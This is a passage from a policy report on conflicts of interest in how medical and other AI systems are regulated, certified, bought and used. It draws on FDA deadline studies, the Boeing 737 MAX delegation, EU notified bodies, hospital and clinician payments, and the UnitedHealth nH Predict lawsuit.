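Review-time goals can also make an agency appear to be working better than it is. The FDA's device centre reportedly lost about 22% of its staff in 2025, while submissions rose from 20,727 to 21,780. It stayed on track to meet its review-time goals, and MedTech Dive noted that its annual report left out the number of staff. The centre may have become more efficient, or its reviewers may be reading less carefully, and the timing figures don't show which. The draft agreement would replace the current hiring targets, which carry penalties, with a promise to report more about staffing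 (FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*).

### What deadlines do to decisions

An agency under time pressure has a reason to risk a bad approval, because managers can see a missed deadline immediately, while a bad approval may go unnoticed for years.

The best evidence comes from drug review, where the FDA has had fee-linked deadlines since 1992. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals pile up just before the deadline. Urgent drugs with a six-month deadline that were still under review were about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. There was no such peak before the deadlines existed.

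Carpenter and colleagues then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later needing a new warning of the most serious kind, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. If 2 in 100 of the other drugs were withdrawn, about 12 in 100 of those approved just before a deadline would be.

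The FDA disputed an earlier version of this research, published in 2008 (Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?*). A plausible alternative explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review and also cause more problems later. However, the comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which were presumably some of the most difficult.

Whether the industry's money is to blame is less clear. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays, even where no formal target applies. Drugs approved in these surges were associated with more hospitalisations and deaths. The harm therefore seems to come from haste, and a regulator funded entirely by taxpayers could have the same problem if it set itself tight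 deadlines. Deadlines may also do more good than harm if they bring enough useful drugs to patients sooner, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge. Neither study covers devices, so the claim that deadlines weaken reviews of medical AI is inferred from drugs.

### How AI devices get clearance

Nearly all AI medical devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The maker of a sepsis alarm could compare it with an older alarm, whose maker had compared it with a still older one. The company generally doesn't have to test the device prospectively on patients or show that patients do better with it.

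*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the FDA's public summaries for 691 devices cleared up to 2023, 96.7% of them through the 510(k) route. Only 53% of the summaries gave details of a study, and six of those studies were randomised trials. Fewer than 5% reported patients' demographics. The number of cleared devices has since reached 1,357, about 78% of them in radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

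A reviewer who clears an AI device on thin evidence may simply be applying the law, so it would be unfair to blame such clearances mainly on fees or deadlines. Congress created the 510(k) route in 1976, about 25 years before it introduced device fees. Fees could still matter indirectly, because they give manufacturers, who benefit from the current standard, a regular part in discussions of the agency's priorities.

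Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 950 devices and found that 60 had been recalled. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, which Lee and colleagues suggest may reflect investors' demand for quick launches. Another possible explanation is that large companies sell more devices and so discover more faults.

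A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), weakens the case for a link between evidence and recalls. Its raw figures show a similar pattern, with recalls of 7.8% of devices that had no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those that had one. But after adjustment for other differences, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% for a typical device without a study and 3.7% for one with a study, and the margins of error overlapped widely. Whether the product included hardware mattered more. Companies recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a machine and 2.1% of standalone software.

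Recalls are also a poor measure of whether an AI device works. Staff notice when a scanner overheats, but if a sepsis alarm misses a third of the patients it should catch, doctors may attribute the deaths to the disease and not to the alarm.

### Careers in the industry

A reviewer at a regulator can often earn much more by joining a company whose products the agency reviews, and may go easy on a possible employer. Reviewers who came from the industry may also see problems from its side.

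The available data on where medical reviewers work after leaving regulators are old and cover small groups. Bien and Prasad, writing in the BMJ in 2016, followed 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the FDA between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 went on to work or consult for drug companies. There are no comparable figures for reviewers of AI devices, only individual examples. Bakul Patel, who had led the FDA's work on digital health, moved to Google in 2022 to work on regulatory strategy for health products. Nothing suggests that he favoured Google while at the FDA.

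Such counts show that people move, but not whether the prospect of moving changes their decisions. Studies of other agencies conflict on this. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in enforcement. Law firms want to hire people who have won difficult cases, so the lawyers had a reason to demonstrate their skill.

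Someone who reviews AI systems and hopes to work in the industry later could have reason to be either rigorous or lenient. A company might want to hire the reviewer who found a flaw everyone else missed, since that person could find flaws in its own systems before the regulator does. But it might also favor reviewers who were helpful to it. The risk of leniency is greater when few outsiders can tell a lenient decision from a reasonable one.

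The strongest argument for letting people move between industry and regulators is that regulators need staff who understand the technology. The European Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate general-purpose AI models. Under its draft rules of March 2026, it would have to consider the experts' contracts and other ties with developers over the previous 12 months. The EU's medicines agency is stricter and bars experts who have worked for the industry in the previous three years. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) makes this comparison and calls the draft too weak.

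The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, but until August 2028 its proposal would let people move straight from an AI developer to evaluating models for the Commission, because so few others are qualified. They could not have any current ties to a developer. After that date, a conflicting tie with any developer in the previous year would exclude them. The proposal would also bar every expert, from the start, from joining a developer for 12 months after the appointment ends.

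It makes sense for conflict-of-interest rules to be stricter about where staff work next than where they worked before. Somebody who used to work at a developer brings useful knowledge along with old loyalties, whereas the hope of a future job there only gives staff a reason to please the developer. However, a good engineer may refuse a temporary post if it means an unpaid year out of the industry afterwards.

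### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work. At Boeing, these employees checked designs and test results on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries and decided their promotions. When Boeing began certifying the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to the company. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

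Two of the new aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to readings from a single faulty sensor.

Boeing had a strong commercial reason to play down MCAS. It wanted pilots to be able to switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training proved necessary. According to the House Transportation Committee's 2020 report, Boeing staff worried in 2013 that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and more training, so they decided to describe it outside the company as part of an existing system. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed.

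The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who did this work. Of those who replied, 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Those are high shares for people whose job was to tell their employer when an aircraft wasn't safe enough. The survey doesn't prove that pressure caused the crashes. Boeing's engineers also made a bad assumption about how quickly pilots would react, and FAA engineers did not fully understand how powerful MCAS had become. The committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists on other safety questions, so ending delegation would not have removed all the pressure.

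Congress reformed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each person who acts for it inside a manufacturer and give them advisers they can consult directly. Managers who interfere with the work of the people acting for the FAA break the law. The FAA must also examine new safety-critical features itself before delegating work on them.

Boeing still pays these employees, however. In February 2024, an expert panel that Congress required under the reform reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit and reduced the opportunities for interference. But managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that determine who loses their job first.

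The case for delegating certification work to manufacturers is mostly practical. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Manufacturers' engineers also know their own aircraft best. Any regulator that had to approve frontier models would also be tempted to delegate, probably more strongly.

A regulator can delegate approvals and still check a sample itself. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some new aircraft, but only in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the others. If Boeing finds noticeably fewer problems in its weeks than the FAA finds in its own, the difference would be worth investigating.

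### Certifiers that manufacturers choose

In the EU, a notified body, often a private company, certifies medical devices and many other products. The manufacturer chooses and pays the body, so this is the developer-pays model written into law. Manufacturers can also shop around. In 2012, reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph invented a hip implant with the same faults as a withdrawn one and found a notified body in Slovakia that was prepared to approve it.

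The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women received its implants. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system since 1997. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and PIP hid the evidence before the visits. TÜV Rheinland did not test the implants or inspect the company's business records. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported that too many implants were rupturing.

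PIP committed the fraud, and a French court convicted its founder in 2013. TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too, and there is no good evidence that it knew about the silicone. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, but had to act on signs that something was wrong. In 2021 an appeal court in Paris held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

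A certifier that competes for clients has little reason to carry out more unannounced audits than the law requires, because they cost money and annoy the customer. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices has since raised the minimum to one every five years. This should help, although a dishonest company could still go a long time without one.

The EU's AI Act also uses notified bodies. Article 31 requires them to be independent of the developer whose system they assess, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in that system. They and their assessors may not help to design, market or use such systems, or provide consultancy that could compromise their judgment. These rules would stop a body from certifying its own advice, but it still has an incentive to win the developer's next contract, because Article 43 lets the developer choose among notified bodies.

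Most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists don't need a notified body. Under Article 43, developers assess their own systems for hiring, education, credit scoring, life and health insurance, critical infrastructure, policing, migration and the courts. Systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits need outside assessment unless the developer fully applies official technical standards. AI in medical devices follows the existing law on devices, so a notified body would normally assess a sepsis alarm.

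The case for self-assessment is that very few bodies are competent to assess such systems, and a compulsory certificate from an incompetent one would create delay and false confidence. Developers also remain legally responsible, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. But fines are effective only if an authority finds the fault, and applicants rarely know why the software rejected them. The Commission can later require outside assessment for more of these uses.

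The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules for notified bodies have applied since August 2025.

### Governments that promote and buy AI

A government may want to attract AI companies, use their products and protect the public from them. Each aim is legitimate, but an official who has to pursue all three has what the National Academies committee would call a conflict of obligation. The conflict becomes harder to manage when one minister is responsible for both investment and safety testing.

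The American testing body for frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Department of Commerce, whose job is to help American business. In June 2025 the department changed the centre's name from the AI Safety Institute and told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. In September 2025 the centre reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones, and the commerce secretary presented the result as proof of American dominance. The finding may well be right, but readers would trust it more if it had come from a body with no mission to help one side. A draft federal bill described by Kalkar and colleagues would also give the centre the main role in licensing outside evaluators.

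Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is also responsible for attracting AI investment to the country. In February 2025, the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and, on the same day, announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, to explore using Claude in public services.

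This arrangement has advantages. Developers may share more with a government that is friendly to them, and a testing body inside government can use classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. The British institute has also published unwelcome results, reporting in December 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. That criticism applied to the whole industry, however, and singling out a company that ministers were courting would be a harder test of the institute's independence.

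Buying AI gives a government another stake in how it is evaluated. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A department that has built its work around a model will not welcome a finding that the model is unsafe. A dispute with a supplier can create the opposite pressure. In February 2026 the Defense Department moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on the use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A government tester reporting on Claude that month could have felt pressure to be harsh.

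Congress has sometimes separated the job of promoting an industry from the job of regulating it. In 1974 it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had done both for nuclear power, and gave safety to a separate regulator. In 1996 it removed the promotion of aviation from the FAA's mission. The FAA's deference to Boeing came after that change, so a narrower mission does not by itself make a regulator independent.

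### Tesla and the road-safety regulator

In February 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety in the United States, dismissed about 30 of its roughly 800 staff. The cuts were part of a government-wide cost-cutting drive publicly led by Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla. At the time, the agency was investigating Tesla's driver-assistance software after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian.

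The Financial Times reported that the dismissals heavily affected the small office that assesses automated driving. Some of the dismissed staff said this would weaken oversight of companies such as Tesla, and critics alleged that Musk had used the cuts to help the company.

No public evidence shows that Musk chose who was dismissed or targeted the office. The automation office may have lost staff simply because the government mostly dismissed people still on probation, and the office, founded in 2023, had many recent recruits. The White House told a court that Musk was formally only an adviser, with no authority to make government decisions.

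Musk still had a conflict of interest. The White House had said that he would withdraw from any matter that presented a conflict, but it left him to decide which ones did. A general programme of job cuts doesn't look like a decision about Tesla, so it could easily fall outside such a rule.

The agency kept investigating Tesla after the cuts. In October 2025 it opened a new inquiry covering about 2.9 million of the company's cars, following reports that the software had driven through red lights and into the wrong lanes. It is therefore hard to argue that the cuts disabled the regulator, but they may have slowed it down by leaving fewer specialists to examine crash data. The public can't know how many more investigations a larger staff would have started.

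## What do clinicians, hospitals and other users gain from adopting an AI system?

Hospitals don't have to buy an AI system that a regulator has approved. Their managers and clinicians can turn down a bad product, or stop using it when they see how it performs on their own patients. But many of them gain something by adopting an approved system. Their decisions affect a lot of patients. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024.

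### Payments to doctors

US law requires drug and device makers to report most of what they give doctors, from lunches to consulting fees, and the government publishes the reports in a database called Open Payments. In *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices*, Bergman, Patel and Shah (2025) searched Open Payments for the companies and products on the FDA's list of AI devices. They counted all payments from companies that sold only AI devices, but only the payments reported for an AI device from companies that also sold other products. They left out research payments, which came to roughly $60 million and often go to institutions.

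From 2017 to 2023, companies paid 46,315 clinicians a total of $59.3 million, an average of about $1,280 each. The annual total rose from $5.3 million to $14.5 million, but that was still only 1% of all device payments in 2023. Nearly 97% of the recipients got food or drink. Half of the payments to neurosurgeons were $65 or less, but the average was $703 because a few were much larger.

The payments went mainly to a few specialties. About 75% of the doctors who treat heart-rhythm disorders received at least one, compared with 8% of diagnostic radiologists, even though most AI devices are for radiology. Ten companies paid about 64% of the total amount, and Biosense Webster alone paid 82.5% of the money that heart-rhythm specialists received.

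Hospitals with at least 400 beds were 1.76 times as likely as those with fewer than 100 to have a doctor who received a payment, after adjustment for other differences. Teaching hospitals were 1.34 times as likely as other hospitals to have one. Some of this is probably because a hospital with more doctors is more likely to have at least one who accepted a payment, even if it was only a meal.

The totals are probably a little low. When Bergman and colleagues checked a random tenth of the FDA's list, their method had captured 89% of the money. They could match only 95 of the 390 companies on the list to the database, but they think most of the others paid doctors nothing. Makers of software that the FDA doesn't regulate, such as many of the tools that write up doctors' notes, may not have to report their payments.

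None of this shows whether the payments changed anyone's decision, because the database doesn't record which devices doctors use. A doctor who received $2,000 from a company may have chosen its product because of the money. Or the company may have hired the doctor because they already knew the product well, or bought lunch at a training session after the hospital had signed the contract. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to know whether doctors used a device more after the first payment, and whether similar colleagues who received nothing did the same.

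Bergman and colleagues cite research on older devices which found that doctors were substantially more likely to use implants from companies that paid them. Payments could well have a similar effect on the use of AI, but surgeons often choose implants themselves, while hospitals tend to buy software for a whole department. A large consulting fee to someone on the purchasing committee may therefore influence adoption more than thousands of free lunches for doctors.

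### What the hospital gains

Developers can also pay hospitals to adopt their systems. Epic, the maker of the disputed sepsis model, had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms, the news site STAT reported in 2021. The payments came from an "honor roll" programme that began in 2017, according to *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Hospitals that started using the algorithms and made other technical upgrades could receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

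Epic's spokesperson replied that hospitals had seen good results, including a 22% fall in sepsis deaths at one health system after it began using the model. Deaths could have fallen for other reasons, and the spokesperson didn't address whether the money influenced the decision to adopt. A million dollars is very little to a large health system, but it could be a lot to the department that recommends the purchase.

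Hospitals also depend on the company that supplies their records system. Replacing the system is expensive and disruptive, so a hospital has reason to stay on good terms with its supplier. The supplier's own AI tools are also easier to install than a rival's, even if the rival's work better. In *Damn it, they’re good*, the physician Robert Wachter describes a contest between the records supplier Epic and AI start-ups in which a tool may only have to be "good enough". Some hospital leaders have closer ties to Epic. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Epic's founder has said three health-system chief executives will help keep the company privately held after she is gone.

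AI can also bring hospitals extra revenue. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, pays hospitals a fixed amount for most stays, so they normally pay for new software themselves. *To pay or not to pay for artificial intelligence applications in radiology* (Lobig, Subramanian and colleagues, 2023) describes some exceptions. For inpatients, Medicare can pay up to 65% of the software's cost for up to three years, but only if the product substantially improves on existing care. It can also pay separately for software used for outpatients, without requiring such an improvement. Software that analyses bile duct scans qualified for outpatient payment with evidence mainly from 3D-printed models. Several of the paper's authors worked for the drug company Bayer.

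Payment for each use can encourage overuse. Suppose a hospital pays a flat $50,000 a year for software that analyzes scans and receives $500 for each use it bills. The hospital covers the annual fee with the first 100 patients and profits from every patient after that, whether or not the patient needed the analysis.

A payer has the opposite incentive, which can make it stricter than the FDA. Medicare rejected two of the three inpatient radiology products that Lobig and colleagues describe, although the FDA had cleared both. One maker had shown that its software sped up stroke treatment, but not that patients did better as a result.

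Software can also increase revenue from ordinary care by finding billing codes that pay more. An American Prospect article (2024) that is very critical of Epic quotes a hospital executive as saying that "before Epic, nobody was able to systematize upcoding." Some higher bills are correct, because busy doctors sometimes forget to record conditions they have treated. But a hospital that tests an AI coding tool has little reason to look hard for overcharges.

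Other savings come from staff time. Healthcare Brew, a trade publication, mentions AI tools that cut a clinician's daily paperwork by 14 minutes. Across 20,000 nurses, that would be about 4,700 hours a day. Some start-ups now guarantee hospitals a financial return, according to OR Manager's *AI vendors bet on guaranteed ROI as competition with Epic intensifies* (2025). The guarantee protects the hospital's budget if the product underperforms, but a product can save money without helping patients.

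### Developer, test site and customer

Some hospitals help build the systems they later test and use. Mayo Clinic, for example, developed software that detects a weak heart from an electrocardiogram, tested it in a randomised trial across its own clinics, and licensed the technology to outside companies. Its researchers disclosed that Mayo might profit from licensing the software but would not profit from using it on its own patients. That limit was sensible, but a good trial result would still make the licence more valuable.

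Suppose a university hospital helped to invent the sepsis alarm and receives 3% of what other hospitals pay for it. The alarm costs $500,000 a year, while a rival's costs $450,000 and catches slightly more cases. If the university hospital buys its own alarm and ten other hospitals follow its example, it will earn $150,000 a year in royalties, so the alarm will cost it $350,000 after royalties. If it buys the rival's, other hospitals will wonder why it doesn't use the alarm it helped to invent.

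The hospital's purchasing committee could exclude the inventors from the vote, but the other members still work for the hospital. It would do better to define success before anyone sees results and to leave the royalties out of the price comparison. It could then run both alarms silently for a few months, recording their alerts without showing them to staff, and ask a hospital with no stake in either alarm to score the results. This would take time, and the rival alarm's maker might not agree to it. A small hospital might not have the staff for such a test, but it is also less likely to have a conflict of interest from inventing one of the alarms.

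### When people with ties find the faults

The researchers who exposed the weaknesses of Epic's first sepsis model worked for a health system that was an Epic customer. They had the patient records, saw when the alerts sounded and knew how doctors treated sepsis. An outsider without ties to Epic would have found the study much harder to do.

Clinicians also notice problems while a system is being built. Khan and colleagues point out that doctors omit information from medical records and use non-standard abbreviations, so developers who see only the data can easily misread it. Rambach, Gleim and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reviewed 37 studies in which clinical staff helped to develop or test AI tools. In several projects, staff influenced which data the developers used and how they labelled it. But the studies rarely discussed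 fairness or bias, and Rambach and colleagues cite a warning that developers can use such consultations to justify decisions they have already made.

This is a good argument for involving clinicians, but a weaker one for giving them shares. Clinicians who use a product already want it to work, and owning shares makes them want it to sell as well. A company could instead pay them a fixed hourly rate for their advice and leave them free to publish what they find. It is also hard to know how often people with ties to a company report the faults they find, because nobody else hears about the ones they don't report.

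### Workload and blame at the bedside

Nurses and doctors rarely receive money for using an AI system, but they can gain time and protection from blame. These two benefits can conflict.

Suppose a nurse gets 12 sepsis alerts in a shift and needs ten minutes to check each one properly. Checking them all takes two hours, and most will be false. If the hospital also expects the nurse to discharge a certain number of patients by noon, the easiest way to meet that target is to dismiss the alerts quickly. Software that saves time doesn't necessarily relieve this pressure, because managers may use the saved time to add patients.

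Clinicians who fear blame have a reason to follow an AI system's alerts. If a patient dies of sepsis after a nurse dismissed an alert, a lawyer will find the alert in the record. A patient who gets unnecessary antibiotics after a false alarm is much less likely to sue. A hospital adds to this pressure if it makes staff justify every override in writing but lets them accept a recommendation with one click.

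It is harder to assign blame when AI acts before a clinician has reviewed the case. Utah is testing an AI system that renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, and a bill in Congress would let AI qualify as a prescriber. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 American clinicians authorized to prescribe, three-quarters of them physicians. At most 5% supported letting AI issue new prescriptions or renew high-risk drugs without a clinician's approval. Support was highest, at 23.5%, for renewing low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions. About two-thirds would not permit AI prescribing unless the system reported its confidence reliably and passed low-confidence cases to a clinician.

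The survey also described four cases in which an AI prescription seriously harmed a patient, and clinicians rated each party's responsibility from 0 to 5. In all four, they assigned more responsibility to organisations, such as the developer and the health system, than to the individual clinician and patient. The gap was smallest when the AI had reported low confidence and a clinician had reviewed the case and agreed with the AI. When the AI had reported high confidence instead, respondents rated the reviewing clinician's responsibility 0.16 points lower.

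Most of the respondents came from a single university-linked hospital system, and LaRocco and colleagues think people with negative views may have been more likely to reply. The survey didn't test whether clinicians would accept the same responsibility if they had too little time to review the case. Respondents also had a stake in the answer, since patients would sue them. One wrote, "If providers are taking liability, they should be compensated." The survey is therefore better evidence of what would persuade clinicians to use such a system than of who ought to be liable.

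### Relying on AI without gaining from it

People also follow bad advice from AI when they gain nothing from it. LaRocco and colleagues describe this automation bias as clinicians' tendency to defer to an AI's recommendation even when it is wrong. It isn't a conflict of interest, because it involves no secondary interest.

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists graded mammograms after seeing suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers gave the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. None of the radiologists had a sales target or earned anything by agreeing with the system.

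Automation bias and self-interest need different remedies. A hospital can reduce automation bias by having clinicians record their own view before they see the AI's. That won't help much if clinicians follow the AI to avoid a lawsuit or finish a shift on time. The hospital then has to change its workload targets or its rules on blame.

Sometimes the best remedy for automation bias is for the system to give no recommendation. LaRocco and colleagues asked what an AI should show a clinician when the AI is uncertain. Only 15% of respondents wanted the patient's data without a recommendation when the case was ambiguous and experts could reasonably disagree, but 47% did when the AI was uncertain because it had data on too few similar patients.

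### Sponsors inside the product

A tool can also serve a third party's commercial interests without the clinician knowing. The clearest example involved simple software rules rather than AI. Practice Fusion, an American company, gave doctors free software for patient records and earned money from drug companies. In January 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. It had put patients at risk by taking nearly $1 million from an opioid maker and letting that company influence an alert that prompted doctors to think about pain treatment.

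Some newer AI tools have a similar business model. OpenEvidence, the specialised tool that Feng and colleagues tested, is free for American doctors and earns money from advertising. No public evidence shows that advertisers influence its answers, and a labelled advertisement beside an answer is much less worrying than a sponsor's hidden influence over the answer. But the company still has a financial reason to avoid upsetting drug makers.

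Such influence would be hard to detect from individual answers. Suppose two drugs are equally good for a common condition, and a tool starts naming the sponsor's drug first. If that switches 2% of a million prescriptions to the sponsor's drug, the sponsor gains 20,000, even though no doctor received a wrong answer. An evaluator would have to compare many answers from before and after the sponsorship began, or see the instructions the developer gave the system.

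Some clinicians surveyed by LaRocco and colleagues worried that drug or AI companies could bias prescribing systems for commercial reasons. Their fears don't show that this happens, but the risk would be greater if the system could prescribe by itself, because the drug could reach the patient before a doctor had a chance to question the choice.

### Insurers and denied care

A hospital that uses a poor sepsis alarm suffers at least some of the consequences, but an insurer that uses AI to decide how much care to cover can profit from mistakes that lead the insurer to pay too little.

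The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with about six million earlier ones and estimates how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth used it for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of ordinary Medicare. In November 2023 patients' families sued the company in Minnesota, alleging that it had let the algorithm override doctors and cut off care that patients needed.

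The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Potter is a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices.

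As Potter explains, the 90% error rate that news reports often give for the algorithm is the share of appealed denials that were overturned, and the plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At that rate, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. We can infer very little about the other 99,800 denials from these appeals, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

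The low appeal rate is better evidence of the insurer's incentives. Suppose each wrongful denial saves the insurer $10,000. If 0.2% of these patients appeal and 90% of them win, the insurer pays back an average of $18 per wrongful denial. Patients appealed about 12% of denials across all Medicare Advantage plans in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals. At those rates, the insurer would pay back about $1,000 on average and keep the other $9,000.

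UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm makes these decisions. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), its lawyers wrote that only physicians can deny care, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. The staff who use the tool, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but not deny it. They use its estimates to plan a patient's discharge and to help decide when to review the case. The lawyers also argued that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control costs. Nursing homes that are paid a daily fee have their own financial interest in longer stays.

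The algorithm could influence denials even if UnitedHealth's account is true. STAT reported that managers had set a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm predicted, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, and Potter adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. Coverage can be denied only after a case is sent to a physician for review, and a nurse with that target has a strong reason to send it on the predicted day, even if the physician then makes an honest decision.

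The court has not yet decided which side is right. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims concern whether UnitedHealth broke its contractual promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 another judge ordered the company to hand over internal documents, granting the plaintiffs' requests at least partly in six of seven categories (Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*).

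The plaintiffs also claim that members overpaid for insurance without the human review they were promised (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026)). UnitedHealth wants to argue that courts can't award damages that would amount to changing premiums filed with a regulator. On 1 September a judge allowed it to add that defence and told both sides to propose new deadlines (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026)). Under the previous timetable, which may now be pushed back, the plaintiffs had until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members, and the case was expected to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026)).

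Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit. Cigna is defending a lawsuit over a different system, which allegedly let its doctors deny claims in batches, at about one claim a second.

The internal records could help settle how much nH Predict affected coverage decisions. If UnitedHealth's physicians ended coverage on the predicted day much more often than on the days just before or after it, the prediction probably influenced them or the staff who sent them the cases. The evidence would be stronger if patients with similar injuries and progress lost coverage on different days because the algorithm had given them different dates.

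## Do disclosure and recusal rules catch the conflicts that matter?

Institutions usually deal with conflicts of interest by asking people to disclose them and, when a conflict is serious, to recuse themselves. Disclosure helps if readers know how much to discount the finding, and recusal if somebody else can do the work. Neither helps much if the rules cover the wrong ties, and the standard that leading AI evaluators have written for themselves omits some important ties.

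### What a conflict rule has to specify

Suppose the statistician who tests the sepsis alarm left its maker 20 months ago, has a brother with $8,000 of the maker's shares, and has a job interview next week with a company that sells a rival alarm. Depending on the disclosure form, the statistician could truthfully declare all three ties or none. The old job counts under a rule that covers the past 36 months, but not under one that covers only the past 12. The brother's shares are exempt if the rule covers only spouses and dependants, or if it sets a $10,000 minimum. The interview is exempt if the rule covers only current jobs, or only ties to the company whose product is under test.

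A disclosure or recusal rule has to specify whose ties count, which kinds, how far back, above what value and to which companies. It also has to specify who decides whether a tie matters and what happens if it does. The report might only mention the tie, or the person might have to withdraw from one decision or from the whole project.

Many medical journals use a form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Authors list all support for the work itself, however old, and then their grants, fees, patents, shares and board posts from the previous 36 months. The form sets no minimum value. It covers any organisation whose interests the article might affect, including competitors of the product's maker, and ends with a catch-all question. Some journals look back further. PNAS, a general science journal, requires 48 months, according to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation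 Pt. 2* by the social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman (2026).

An author who declares a tie can usually still publish, but the committee expects editors and peer reviewers to withdraw from a manuscript if a tie could bias them. The stricter rule makes sense because they judge the case that the author makes. An evaluator of AI systems both gathers the evidence and decides whether it is good enough, so a rule designed for authors is probably too weak.

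The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. As Bak-Coleman describes it, a panelist's tie to a company is relevant if the company makes a product that "competes for use with a product addressed in the document." A cardiologist who advises the maker of one blood thinner therefore has a relevant tie when the panel considers another company's blood thinner. The cardiologist can join the discussion but can't vote on the related recommendations.

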